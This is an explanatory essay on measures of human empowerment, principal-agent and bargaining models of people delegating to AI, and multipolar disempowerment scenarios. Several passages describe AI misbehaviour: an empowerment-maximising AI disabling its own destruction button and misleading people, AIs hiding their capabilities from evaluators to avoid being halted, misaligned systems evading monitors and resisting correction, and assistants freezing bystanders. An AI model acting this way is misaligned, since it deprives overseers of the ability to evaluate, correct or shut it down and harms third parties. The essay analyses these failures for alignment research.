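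People also need to know what their options do, which empowerment doesn't measure. If someone swapped the labels on two buttons marked "school" and "clinic", Alice would still have 1 bit of empowerment but would get the wrong building every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a related quantity, how much one can infer from events about which goal a person was pursuing. In their example, this quantity is 0.9 bits whether people get what they want 90% of the time or never.

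These examples weaken an early hope for the approach. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots could use empowerment to protect their human partners without first understanding human language and conventions. A robot using empowerment might well learn not to trap or injure someone, but it would not learn that the person prefers a school to seven switches.

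### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could achieve. They give the AI a wide range of possible goals, each of which is a set of states of the world that someone might want to bring about. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal the person actually has. For each goal *g*, it estimates the chance *V*(*g*) that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is

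*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²,

where the sum runs over all the goals. The square, which is the researchers' preferred setting, makes reliable options count for more. If Alice could certainly bring about any one of four futures for her town, her power would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt worked only half the time, it would be log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

The AI's estimates of people's power allow for the fact that people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and may be wrong about what others will do. Suppose Alice is eleven times as likely to pick the option she wants as each other option. With ten options, she picks the one she wants 55% of the time, and her power is about 1.6 bits. With a hundred, she does so only 10% of the time, and her power falls to zero. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer her all hundred and count them as 6.6 bits.

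This measure therefore gives an AI a reason to help people understand their options. If a good explanation made Alice 101 times as likely to pick the option she wanted, the hundred options would be worth about 4.7 bits to her. The AI also has a reason to label its buttons truthfully and commit to doing what the labels describe, because people in the model expect the worst from anything the AI hasn't ruled out.

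#### Protecting people with few options

An AI could raise total power by concentrating it in a few people. To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham give the most weight in the AI's objective to those with the least power. In effect, each person adds −1 divided by their number of options to the AI's score. If Alice and Bob have two options each, the score is −½ − ½ = −1. If the AI takes away one of Alice's options, she alone contributes −1, so even unlimited options for Bob can't raise the score above −1.

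But this protects Alice only against gains to one other person. Suppose Alice and two others have two options each, for a total of −1.5. If Alice drops to one and the others rise to eight each, the total improves to −1 − ⅛ − ⅛ = −1.25. Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the general rule in a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. With an inequality setting of ξ, which is 1 in this example, nobody loses their last real choice for the sake of up to 2^ξ − 1 others who started with the same number of options. Protecting one person against gains to everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33. At that setting, the AI would attend almost only to the people with the fewest options.

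Alice's AI would then hardly be working for her. She has more options than most people, so it might well prefer to spend her profits on others. That could be good for the world, but she wouldn't expect it from an AI that runs her firm and is trying to do what she asks.

#### What the tests showed

The 2025 paper tests the measure in a small grid world with one simulated human, who wants to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot doesn't know the human's goal, and treats every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, so it helped without learning what the human wanted. But the test had only one human, so it couldn't show how the robot handles inequality, and opening the door had no downside for anyone.

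Heitzig and Potham also analyze theoretically how such an AI would behave in harder cases. It would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. This fails the first condition that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility. If Alice's AI overestimated how much it was helping her, it would remove the option she needed most. The AI might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than it gave people by doing research whose results only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

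### When one person's options cost another's

Suppose Alice's AI reserves twenty berths at the port so that she can ship her pumps whenever she likes. She uses only three, and Bob can't get any. The AI kept Alice's options open by taking berths that Bob also needed, though it never meant to harm him.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often an assistant that helps one person disempowers someone else. They generated small grid worlds containing a user, an assistant that works for the user, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each try to reach squares that keep changing, and boxes can block their way. The researchers measured how much each person's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later, given how all three actually behaved. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence than it would with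 an assistant that acts at random.

Some assistants were trained to maximise the user's empowerment, and others to guess the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Guesses the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
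| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. Some blocked the bystander's path, and one sat on the square the bystander wanted to reach. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no use for that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

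The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant was weak, but when it was powerful, keeping the user's options open did much less harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that guesses goals treats the bystander as a nuisance and freezes them. The other assistant calculates the user's options on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it gains less by stopping them. If that is the reason, the advantage comes from how the researchers modelled the bystander and may not appear elsewhere. The percentages also measure how many layouts caused any loss, not how large the losses were.

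The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this assistant increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their own goals significantly less often. Someone also has to decide how much each person's options count, and Yang and colleagues say there is no correct answer. A company that sells AI to Alice has an incentive to give Bob's options a low weight. Alice may not know that Bob lost anything, and Bob's own AI can protect him only if it has enough bargaining power.

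### Options that have to close

While Alice's plot of land is empty, she can still build a school, a clinic or a factory on it. But nobody can learn to read there until she builds the school, and an AI that tried to maximise her remaining options would favour leaving the plot empty. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an empowerment-maximising AI won't go to a state with low empowerment, even if the goal lies there.

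A partial answer is that the AI should leave choices open and let Alice close them. Heitzig and Potham's measure supports this, because a goal she can never achieve adds nothing to her power. Their AI may ask her to confirm an irreversible order, but it eventually obeys. In their example, people make a mistake at each step 10% of the time. Asking for one confirmation raises the person's chance of getting what they want from 89% to 96%, with a slight discount for delay. Asking for a second would lower it a little, because people also make mistakes when they confirm.

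Alice can't confirm everything, though, because her firm's plans change many times a day and nearly every change rules something out. Her AI has to decide which losses matter enough to tell her about, and it can't decide this just by counting options. A choice among a thousand paint colours for her pumps is about 10 bits, while a choice between two possible futures for her town is only 1 bit, so an AI that had to give up one of these choices and only counted options would keep the choice of paint.

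Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter. Heitzig and Potham treat every goal on the list equally, so someone must instead decide which goals to list. They hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, and they warn that a convenient but inaccurate list could lead the AI into wishful thinking. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being. They concede that working out everyone's future agency may be impossible, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical starting point.

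This objection shows that an AI must rely on some values to preserve options, but those values may be fairly undemanding. Christiano and colleagues expect almost any future Alice to want to stay alive and keep some influence, and an AI could act on these wishes without knowing whether she will prefer a school or a clinic. The approach works less well when people disagree about whether an option should exist at all, such as the option to demolish a historic town centre.

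Keeping options open also helps little when waiting itself removes an option. If the town's children are eight now, they will be adults in ten years, whether or not Alice has decided on a school. Her AI can warn her about the deadline only if it recognises that she would mind losing this option. Even with a warning, she needs to know enough about the town to decide in time.

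## Formal models of delegation and bargaining

Alice can ask her AI for advice and decide for herself, or she can let it decide. Economists compare these arrangements using models in which one side knows more than the other and the two want slightly different things. With these models, they can calculate how much worse off her ignorance leaves her. But the models assume that what she is deciding about is securely hers, so economists need a model of bargaining to study whether she will keep it.

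### Advice from an agent who knows more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message doesn't directly affect either one's payoff, and the receiver can't check it.

Suppose Alice has to choose the size of a new factory, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best size for her, θ, depends on future demand. Her AI knows θ, but as far as she can tell every value is equally likely. If she builds a factory of size *a*, she loses (*a* − θ)². The AI would like the factory to be larger than θ by *b*, its bias, so its own loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)². Alice knows *b*. Economists most often use this version, with equally likely values and squared losses, in applications, according to *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007).

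With no advice, Alice does best to build a factory of size 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Suppose the AI advises her and its bias is 0.1. If she believed its reports of θ, it would add 0.1 to each to get the factory it wanted. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so it would add more, and soon she would learn nothing from the exact figure. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the adviser in effect reveals only which interval the true value lies in.

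With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two intervals. The AI says "small" if θ is below 0.3 and "large" if it is above. Alice then builds a factory whose size is the midpoint of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is 0.3 because the AI has no preference between the two messages there. When θ is 0.3, it would like a factory of size 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of the sizes Alice might build. It prefers the result of saying "small" when θ is lower and the result of saying "large" when θ is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

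Within an interval of length ℓ, Alice's average loss is ℓ²/12, and θ has probability ℓ of falling there. Her expected loss is therefore

(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031.

The most informative equilibrium is the best the person can hope for from plain advice. There is always another equilibrium in which she ignores the AI and it has no reason to say anything useful. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that puts language models in the adviser's position, compares how much they reveal with the most informative equilibrium. A model that reveals more than that is revealing more than a self-interested adviser would under this theory.

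### Letting the agent decide

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares advice with delegation. If Alice lets the AI choose, it always builds a factory 0.1 too large for her, and she loses 0.1² = 0.01, a third of what she loses when she takes advice and decides for herself.

| Who decides | Loss with no bias | Loss with a bias of 0.1 | Loss with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
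| Alice, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Alice, after advice | 0 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The AI | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

Delegation does better at a bias of 0.1 because the AI uses everything it knows, whereas advice loses most of the detail. The AI also does better, with an expected loss of zero when it decides and about 0.041 when it advises. Dessein shows that a principal generally prefers delegation to advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. Alice should delegate if the bias is below about 0.29. Above that, she does better to decide by herself, and no advice would be informative.

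If the AI has no bias, Alice loses nothing by delegating, even though she knows nothing about demand. She would also lose nothing by taking its advice, since the AI would have no reason to distort it. This supports the view that people with aligned AI don't have to understand their world. A slight bias doesn't change the conclusion much, because the loss from delegating grows with the square of the bias and is only 0.0001 at a bias of 0.01. She would lose more by insisting on making the decision herself.

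The case for delegation also gets stronger as the world gets harder to follow. Suppose Alice becomes less certain about demand, so that θ could lie anywhere between 0 and 2. With a bias of 0.1, her loss rises to 0.333 without advice and to about 0.064 with advice, but stays at 0.01 if she delegates.

This assumes that Alice knows the bias. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is 0.5 and an 80% chance that there is none, delegation has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is still better than building without knowing the market. At a 40% chance the loss is 0.10, which is worse. So Alice doesn't need to understand the pump market, but she does need to know something about her AI. The model also covers only one decision, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI with a slight bias towards large factories uses them to gain a little more control over the next decision.

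#### Vetoes, limits and go-betweens

Alice might want to delegate but keep a right to refuse. Dessein finds that keeping a veto, even though the principal doesn't have to use it, usually makes her worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An AI that expects refusals will propose what Alice is likely to accept instead of what the facts call for, and because she doesn't know the facts, she will sometimes refuse a good plan. The exception for extreme conflict matters because people want an off switch mainly in case the AI turns out to be very different from what they thought, and a model with a small known bias leaves that possibility out.

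A limit works better than a veto here. Suppose Alice forbids any factory larger than 0.9. The AI builds the size it prefers until θ reaches 0.8. Above that it builds 0.9, which is closer on average to what she wants than the size it would otherwise choose. Her expected loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087. She can set this limit without learning anything about demand, as long as she knows whether the AI prefers larger or smaller factories than she does, and by how much.

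She could also put someone between herself and the AI. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. A senior official with the opposite bias to the junior's can make the junior more willing to be truthful by filtering what the minister hears. For some degrees of misalignment, the minister then does better than by delegating. Random errors in communication can also help. Blume and colleagues recount the economist Roger Myerson's example of a sender whose only messenger is a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations, so the receiver knows the situation if the pigeon arrives but can't be sure if it doesn't. A sender who wouldn't reveal the truth directly may accept this, and both sides can gain. Blume and colleagues prove that a small amount of noise can improve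 on plain advice at almost every level of bias.

#### When the agent chooses what to learn

In the models so far, the AI knows θ from the start. Deimen and Szalay (2017) consider an expert who first chooses what to find out. If he has the power to decide, he learns what would be best for himself and does it. An expert who has to persuade the principal knows that she will discount advice based on such information. In some cases this leads him to learn things that are equally useful to both of them, and the principal then does better by keeping the decision.

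Alice may therefore have a reason to stay in charge even if she never understands the details, because her AI will then study what matters to her as well as what matters to it. She loses this reason if she and the AI want the same thing. Staying in charge may also make no difference in practice, since in another model Deimen and Szalay find that the informed party gets its way regardless of who has formal authority.

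### Whether smarter agents exploit their principals more

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson applied this kind of economics to a scenario by Christiano, in which AI pursues goals that are easy to measure and people gradually lose control of their society. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* treats the scenario as a claim about agency rents, the extra agents can earn because their principals can't see everything they know and do.

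Suppose Alice needs her roof repaired but can't tell whether the job will cost the contractor $60,000 or $80,000. She has to offer $80,000 to be sure that someone will do it. A contractor with the lower cost keeps $20,000 as a rent. A cleverer contractor with the same costs would get no more, and a second low-cost contractor would bid the price down.

Hanson argues that rents and failures probably grow in proportion to the activity. If AI lets people do twice as much, they might lose twice as much to their agents and still come out well ahead. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate with each other. They haven't found that smarter agents are worse, all else being equal. The agents in their models usually reason perfectly, yet the rents are typically modest. Hanson imagines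 a rich twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid advisers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to make the case for it.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it didn't. In his view, ordinary rents make AI systems richer as a group, which reduces people's share of influence even if it doesn't reduce their wealth. Suppose people's income rises from 100 to 200 while AI systems' income rises from nothing to 300. People's income has doubled, but their share of the total has fallen from 100% to 40%. They become poorer in absolute terms only if this later leads to a conflict or a race for scarce resources. Principal-agent models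 cover how much the agents earn, but not what they do with it.

Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the existing models are very informative about agents who are far more capable than their principals. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them this assumption would be easy to drop. Suppose someone rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and thinks only of carbon capture, but a chemical reaction would also reduce it and indirectly kill everyone. The reward then encourages the agent to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption that the principal doesn't know every action.

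Hanson has replied that one could make similar complaints about any area of theory. Some researchers want to use principal-agent theory more. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and misaligned goals are what the theory studies, and that it already has definitions for some of the behaviour that AI researchers call scheming.

The factory model supports Hanson up to a point. Suppose the AI's bias of 0.1 adds 0.01 to Alice's expected loss and its error in estimating θ adds 0.02, for a total of 0.03. A cleverer AI with the same bias and no error would reduce her expected loss to 0.01, but if it also had twice the bias, her loss would rise to 0.04. A cleverer AI helps Alice if its goals stay close to hers, but she can't learn from the models whether they will.

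The child's fortune also depends on other people. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III. His age may not have been to blame, since adult kings have also lost their thrones to trusted subordinates, but the case shows that an agent's rents are modest only while someone enforces the rules. Most agency models assume that courts enforce every contract. Carlier and Davidson expect people to quickly stop using AI if they can't enforce contracts with it, but people can do that only if they notice the problem and can manage without the AI. If they can't, what they keep depends on what they could get by bargaining.

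### A bargain between people and AI

Mohseni asks whether people would stay better off than they were before AI if they had to bargain with it. His model treats humanity and AI as two parties that divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

1 − *e*⁻ˢˣ,

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. More resources always help people, but each addition helps less than the one before. Before AI, people have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.632. This is the pre-AI baseline.

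The AI's payoff depends on four things:

- Its capability, κ, is how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources.
- Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if people's share fell below the minimum needed to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. (This θ has nothing to do with the size of Alice's factory.)
- Its bargaining power, *p*, has Mohseni's narrow sense, which leaves out the disagreement points.
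- Its alignment, α, is the weight it puts on people's payoff. It puts the remaining weight, 1 − α, on its own goal.

If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline, so their disagreement point is (1 − δ) × 0.632. In most of the paper, the AI's disagreement point is what it would get with all the resources and no human help.

#### How much alignment people need

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, so *s* = 5. People then need a share of only 0.2 to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Suppose also that the AI no longer needs them for anything. Leaving them this share costs it 0.2κ of its own goal, which it weights by 1 − α. In return people get a payoff of 0.632, which it weights by α. The AI comes out ahead only if 0.632α is greater than 0.2κ(1 − α), which means that α has to be above

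0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.632).

The required alignment is about 0.76 at a capability of 10 and about 0.97 at 100. The result doesn't depend on how the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the required alignment is higher, at about 0.84 and 0.98. An AI that can set the terms will stop giving when the next bit of resources is worth more to it than to people, which may be before people have what they need.

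A fixed level of alignment therefore does less for people as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose the AI has an alignment of 0.97 and all the bargaining power. At a capability of 10, it would choose to give people a payoff of 0.94, well above the baseline. At 100, they would get 0.38, assuming they would get less than that if bargaining broke down. At 1,000, the AI would give them just enough to keep them from walking away.

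In the factory model, Alice lost almost nothing from a small misalignment because her AI's bias stayed at 0.1 however capable it was. In Mohseni's model, by contrast, greater capability makes every unit of resources worth more to the AI, so the small weight it puts on its own goal gradually outweighs the large weight it puts on people. Neither model shows which assumption fits real AI.

The exact numbers mean little on their own because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. Mohseni relies only on the trend. If the AI's gain from extra resources grows without limit relative to people's, the required alignment approaches 1 in any units.

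#### Getting by without alignment

An AI that doesn't care about people may still give them resources in exchange for what it needs. If it could keep half of its productivity without them, it would give them as much as half of the resources for their cooperation, which is more than the 0.2 they need. If it could keep 90% of its productivity without them (an independence of 0.9), it would give them at most 0.1, and they would fall below the baseline. Capability makes no difference, because it raises what the AI gets with and without people in the same proportion.

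People may not receive the full value of their cooperation, however. If the AI depends on them completely but has all the bargaining power, and a breakdown would leave them with half of their pre-AI baseline, they end up with only that half, 0.316. Competition between AI systems for people's cooperation would raise people's share, but only up to the value of what they supply, which is still a share of 0.1 at an independence of 0.9.

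If people can harm the AI when bargaining fails, this adds to the leverage they have from its dependence on them. If they can destroy 15% of its potential output, they could obtain a share of up to 0.25 even when its independence is 0.9. But if the AI becomes ten times as capable while the damage they can do stays the same in absolute terms, the 15% shrinks to 1.5% and their maximum share falls to about 0.115.

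### What people can't see in the bargain

Most of the model assumes that both sides know the facts. Mohseni drops this assumption in a version where people can halt an AI if it seems too capable. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to a highly capable AI, that it loses 2 by hiding its ability, and that evaluators catch 30% of the AIs that hide. Hiding gives it a 70% chance of continuing, which is worth 7, more than the 2 it loses, so it hides. Aligned and misaligned AIs both hide as long as people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable and such AIs are not too common. People then can't rely on an evaluation to decide which systems to halt, and catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't show that it is misaligned.

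In Mohseni's model, "aligned" means that the AI puts some weight on people's payoff. An aligned AI hides its capabilities because it knows that it would benefit people and that they would halt it by mistake. An AI that was trying to do what people want would consider that they want to know what it can do. An AI that was corrigible in the sense of Soares and colleagues wouldn't deceive people even for their own good. Mohseni recommends that people not base the decision to halt on capability alone, since that gives every capable AI a reason to hide its capabilities.

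#### Caring about a proxy

Training may also produce an AI that cares about a measurable proxy for how well people are doing. Mohseni represents the quality of the proxy by its fidelity, ψ, from 0 to 1. The AI then bargains like one that cares about people directly but has a lower alignment of

αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

If an AI has a nominal alignment of 0.97 and the fidelity is 0.1, its effective alignment is about 0.76. In the example with *s* = 5, the minimum alignment is roughly 0.97 for a capability of 100 and roughly 0.76 for a capability of 10.

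This treatment of proxies is mild because the part of the proxy that doesn't track people's payoff is a constant, so the AI has no reason to act on it. A perfectly aligned AI would behave perfectly even with a poor proxy, provided the proxy's fidelity was above zero. In Christiano's company run on metrics, by contrast, the measure rewards harmful changes, such as the pump seals that leak after three years. An AI optimizing hard for such a measure could leave people worse off than the formula implies.

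#### Being able to correct the AI

If people want only comfort, Mohseni accepts the argument that an AI with modest goals would have little reason to take anything from them, because keeping them comfortable would require so little. But people may also value the ability to correct the AI, and an AI with its own goal has a reason to resist correction.

In this version, people put a weight *c* on having control, and they use it to correct the AI with probability ρ. The AI's goal is limited, and under the bargain it achieves a value *g* between 0 and 1. If the AI has all the bargaining power, and no amount of comfort would make up for losing all control, people stay above their baseline only if

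α ≥ ρ*g* / (ρ*g* + *c*).

With ρ = 0.5, *g* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.4, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.5. If people become certain to use their control, the minimum rises to 0.67. Better oversight makes the AI lose more by accepting it, so the AI must be more aligned with people to accept it. But the required alignment doesn't rise with capability.

Oddly, the formula implies that if Alice understands so little that she would correct her AI only 5% of the time, an alignment of about 0.09 is enough for the AI to let her keep the controls. She values having them, and the AI loses almost nothing by leaving them with her. This counts as a good outcome in the model because control has the same value there whether or not she knows when to use it.

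### Who keeps the leverage

The model so far has treated humanity as a single party, but people own different things. Suppose data centres need pumps for cooling, and Alice's firm is one of several that could supply them equally well. The AI can buy from whichever firm asks for the least, so the firms undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Mohseni proves that this happens however much the AI depends on the pumps. People have leverage only if they control a chokepoint, something the AI needs and can't get from anyone else. The pump makers could create one by agreeing to sell together.

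He gives an example in which 5% of people control the computing that AI depends on, and AI has a capability of 100. This small group stays above its baseline with no alignment until the AI can keep 92% of its productivity without the group. Everyone else needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more from a breakdown. If they matched the small group in both respects, they would need no alignment at 0.5 either. Humanity as a whole could therefore be above the baseline while most people are below it. A similar mechanism appears in arguments about gradual disempowerment, in which institutions that no longer need most people's work stop serving them.

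#### Which AI systems spread

People also have to keep the AI aligned over time. Suppose aligned systems leave people 20% of their resources, misaligned ones leave them nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned systems and take half of their resources, misaligned systems lose 15% on average. This is less than the 20% that aligned systems give up, so the misaligned ones spread.

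Oversight gets harder if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. Suppose they would catch 80% of misaligned systems if every monitor were aligned, and the penalty is again half. The expected penalty starts at 0.4 but falls as more of the monitors are misaligned. Misaligned systems die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

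Customers can punish misaligned AI too, by switching to a competitor. Alice's understanding might matter here, since a customer who can't tell good service from bad has no reason to switch. She could rely on someone else's evaluation, but then that evaluator has to be trustworthy.

#### Promises that come too late

An early, binding promise from the AI would also help. In a two-period version of the model, people can halt the development of more capable AI after the first period, and they do so if they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the current one, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. If the AI could bind itself in advance to a fair division, people would have no reason to stop. But the promise has to hold even if the AI later becomes able to outwit whoever enforces it, and its terms depend on who has leverage when they are agreed.

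More alignment doesn't always reduce wasteful halting. In Mohseni's example, people halt wastefully in 65% of the cases he tried when the AI has no alignment, and in 86% when its alignment is 0.8. The more aligned AI gives them such a good bargain in the first period that they have more to lose. The problem disappears only when alignment exceeds about 0.995.

### Objections to the bargaining model

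The model's high alignment requirements come largely from the assumption that AI goals are insatiable. If the AI's goal is satiable, extra capability doesn't keep increasing its desire for people's share, and the required alignment stays bounded. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings under both assumptions. Among the cases where the AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could make a breakdown very harmful to people, the median required alignment was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 when the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability. Under the second assumption, no case in the whole set required an alignment of 0.9 or more. These figures describe the settings he chose and aren't probabilities.

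Growth could help in a similar way. If the productivity of the resources people hold rises from 5 to 50 while the AI's capability rises from 10 to 100, people need a share of only 0.02, and the lower bound on alignment stays at 0.76. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that people's needs can shrink forever, since they will always require some land, food and energy. Growth also gives an indifferent AI no reason to support people, even if doing so would take only a small share of resources. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although the country could easily have afforded to feed them.

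An AI that didn't need people might leave them alone, in which case a breakdown would make them no worse off than before. Mohseni agrees, but points out that an AI can harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Others expect institutions to protect people. Hanson has argued that a law all parties accept matters most, and that under it people could live on income from what they own. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides gain from repeated trade. Mohseni answers that an AI will respect such arrangements only while the gains from trade or the penalties for breaking the rules are large enough. If the law still binds after people have lost their leverage, something must be enforcing it. That could be another AI, whose attitude to people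 then matters, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which he regards as a form of alignment.

This answer is weaker if millions of people like Alice have AI that serves them, because those systems can enforce property law against the few that don't serve people. Mohseni's result about which systems spread suggests how this enforcement could fail, but doesn't show that it must.

### Where understanding would come in

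The model has no variable for how well people understand their world. If AI is perfectly aligned with humanity, people do well even if they know very little, because there is nothing to bargain over. If it isn't, people could get a bad deal because they have nothing to offer, even if they understand everything.

Understanding could still affect some of the quantities that the model takes as given, such as how productive resources are in human hands. Suppose people are so confused by the new economy that AI only doubles what they can do with their resources, instead of multiplying it by five. They then need a share of 0.5 to be as well off as before, and at a capability of 10 the required alignment rises from 0.76 to 0.89. But they might not need to understand the economy if an aligned AI could use the resources well for them.

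If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the bargaining is between people, and Mohseni's α stands for how much those who control the AI care about everyone else. This is frightening for people who have no AI and nothing that the AI's owners need. Alice is better placed because she has a capable AI and a firm.

Her ignorance can hurt her in a bargain with a supplier if she sets the terms herself, but not if she leaves them to her AI. Suppose she doesn't know that the supplier can now outbid her for steel, and she tells her AI never to accept less than the 3 million dollars a year she used to earn alone. An AI that simply followed her instruction would reject the supplier's offer of 2 million and leave her with nothing. An AI that told her about the steel would give her a chance to change her mind.

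## Scenarios in which each AI serves its owner and humanity still loses influence

Alice's AI can tell her that a supplier now outbids her for steel, but it can't stop the world's pump makers from racing one another. Some researchers think such races could make humanity lose its influence even if each AI did what its owner asked. They argue mostly from scenarios, invented histories of the future in which no single step looks like a takeover.

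### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes the most discussed of these scenarios. "Multipolar" means that many parties have powerful AI. In the story, software companies compete to sell a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. The assistant can do nearly all of a manager's work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. With robotic factories, they eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it.

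At first people benefit, because the firms give departing workers generous retirement packages and sell their goods very cheaply. Regulators lose track of the firms because the firms have replaced banks with digital currencies that leave no paper trail. Low prices also make it hard to take the firms to court, since antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers benefit. Board members can no longer tell whether their own firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

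Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, firms automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In the third, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones loosen theirs or lose significance. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI might therefore change little, and he thinks people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

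Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) retells the story and explains why the firms become harmful. Fast institutions prefer to deal with other fast institutions. Once they make and buy everything they need among themselves, they have no business reason to protect people.

### The chief executive that stops checking in

In the discussion under the post, Critch described a version of the story in which the AI obeys. Many readers took the original to be about misaligned AI, because it describes the firms' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters left over from training. In Critch's version, a board appoints an automated chief executive and meets with it regularly to keep its decisions closer to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, the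 board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never manage to agree to stop.

Suppose the board can review 40 decisions at a meeting. In the first year it meets weekly and the firm makes 400 decisions a week, so the board sees a tenth of them. Later it meets monthly and the firm makes 40,000 decisions a month, so it sees one in a thousand. A few years after that, it meets quarterly and sees 40 of 4 million decisions. The AI has followed every instruction, including the instruction to stop asking, and the board still has all its legal powers. But each time the board considers loosening its oversight, it knows less about the firm than it did the last time.

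Christiano didn't accept that this AI was aligned. He said that an AI that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further and further from what the owner wants is a paradigm example of misalignment, and so is one that takes people's property and gives it back only if they check on it every day. An aligned firm would be just as automated and would trade in the same network, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked when the shareholders stopped benefiting, and why an aligned chief executive that saw a catastrophe coming wouldn't explain it to its board.

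Critch replied that he thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. Because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, an AI that is very slightly misaligned could do great damage over a million decisions. But this calculation applies only if the errors compound. An AI chief executive that is trying to do what its board wants will go back and correct some of its errors, and it will look hardest for the ones that could be fatal.

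Christiano is right about the end of the story, given the definition of intent alignment used for Alice's AI. An AI that knew its firm was helping to destroy the oxygen supply, but said nothing because no board meeting was scheduled, would not be trying to do what its board wanted. The early part of the story is harder to dismiss, because the AI warned the board honestly and the board overruled it, expecting to lose to competitors otherwise. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining.

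#### Two systems that are mostly aligned

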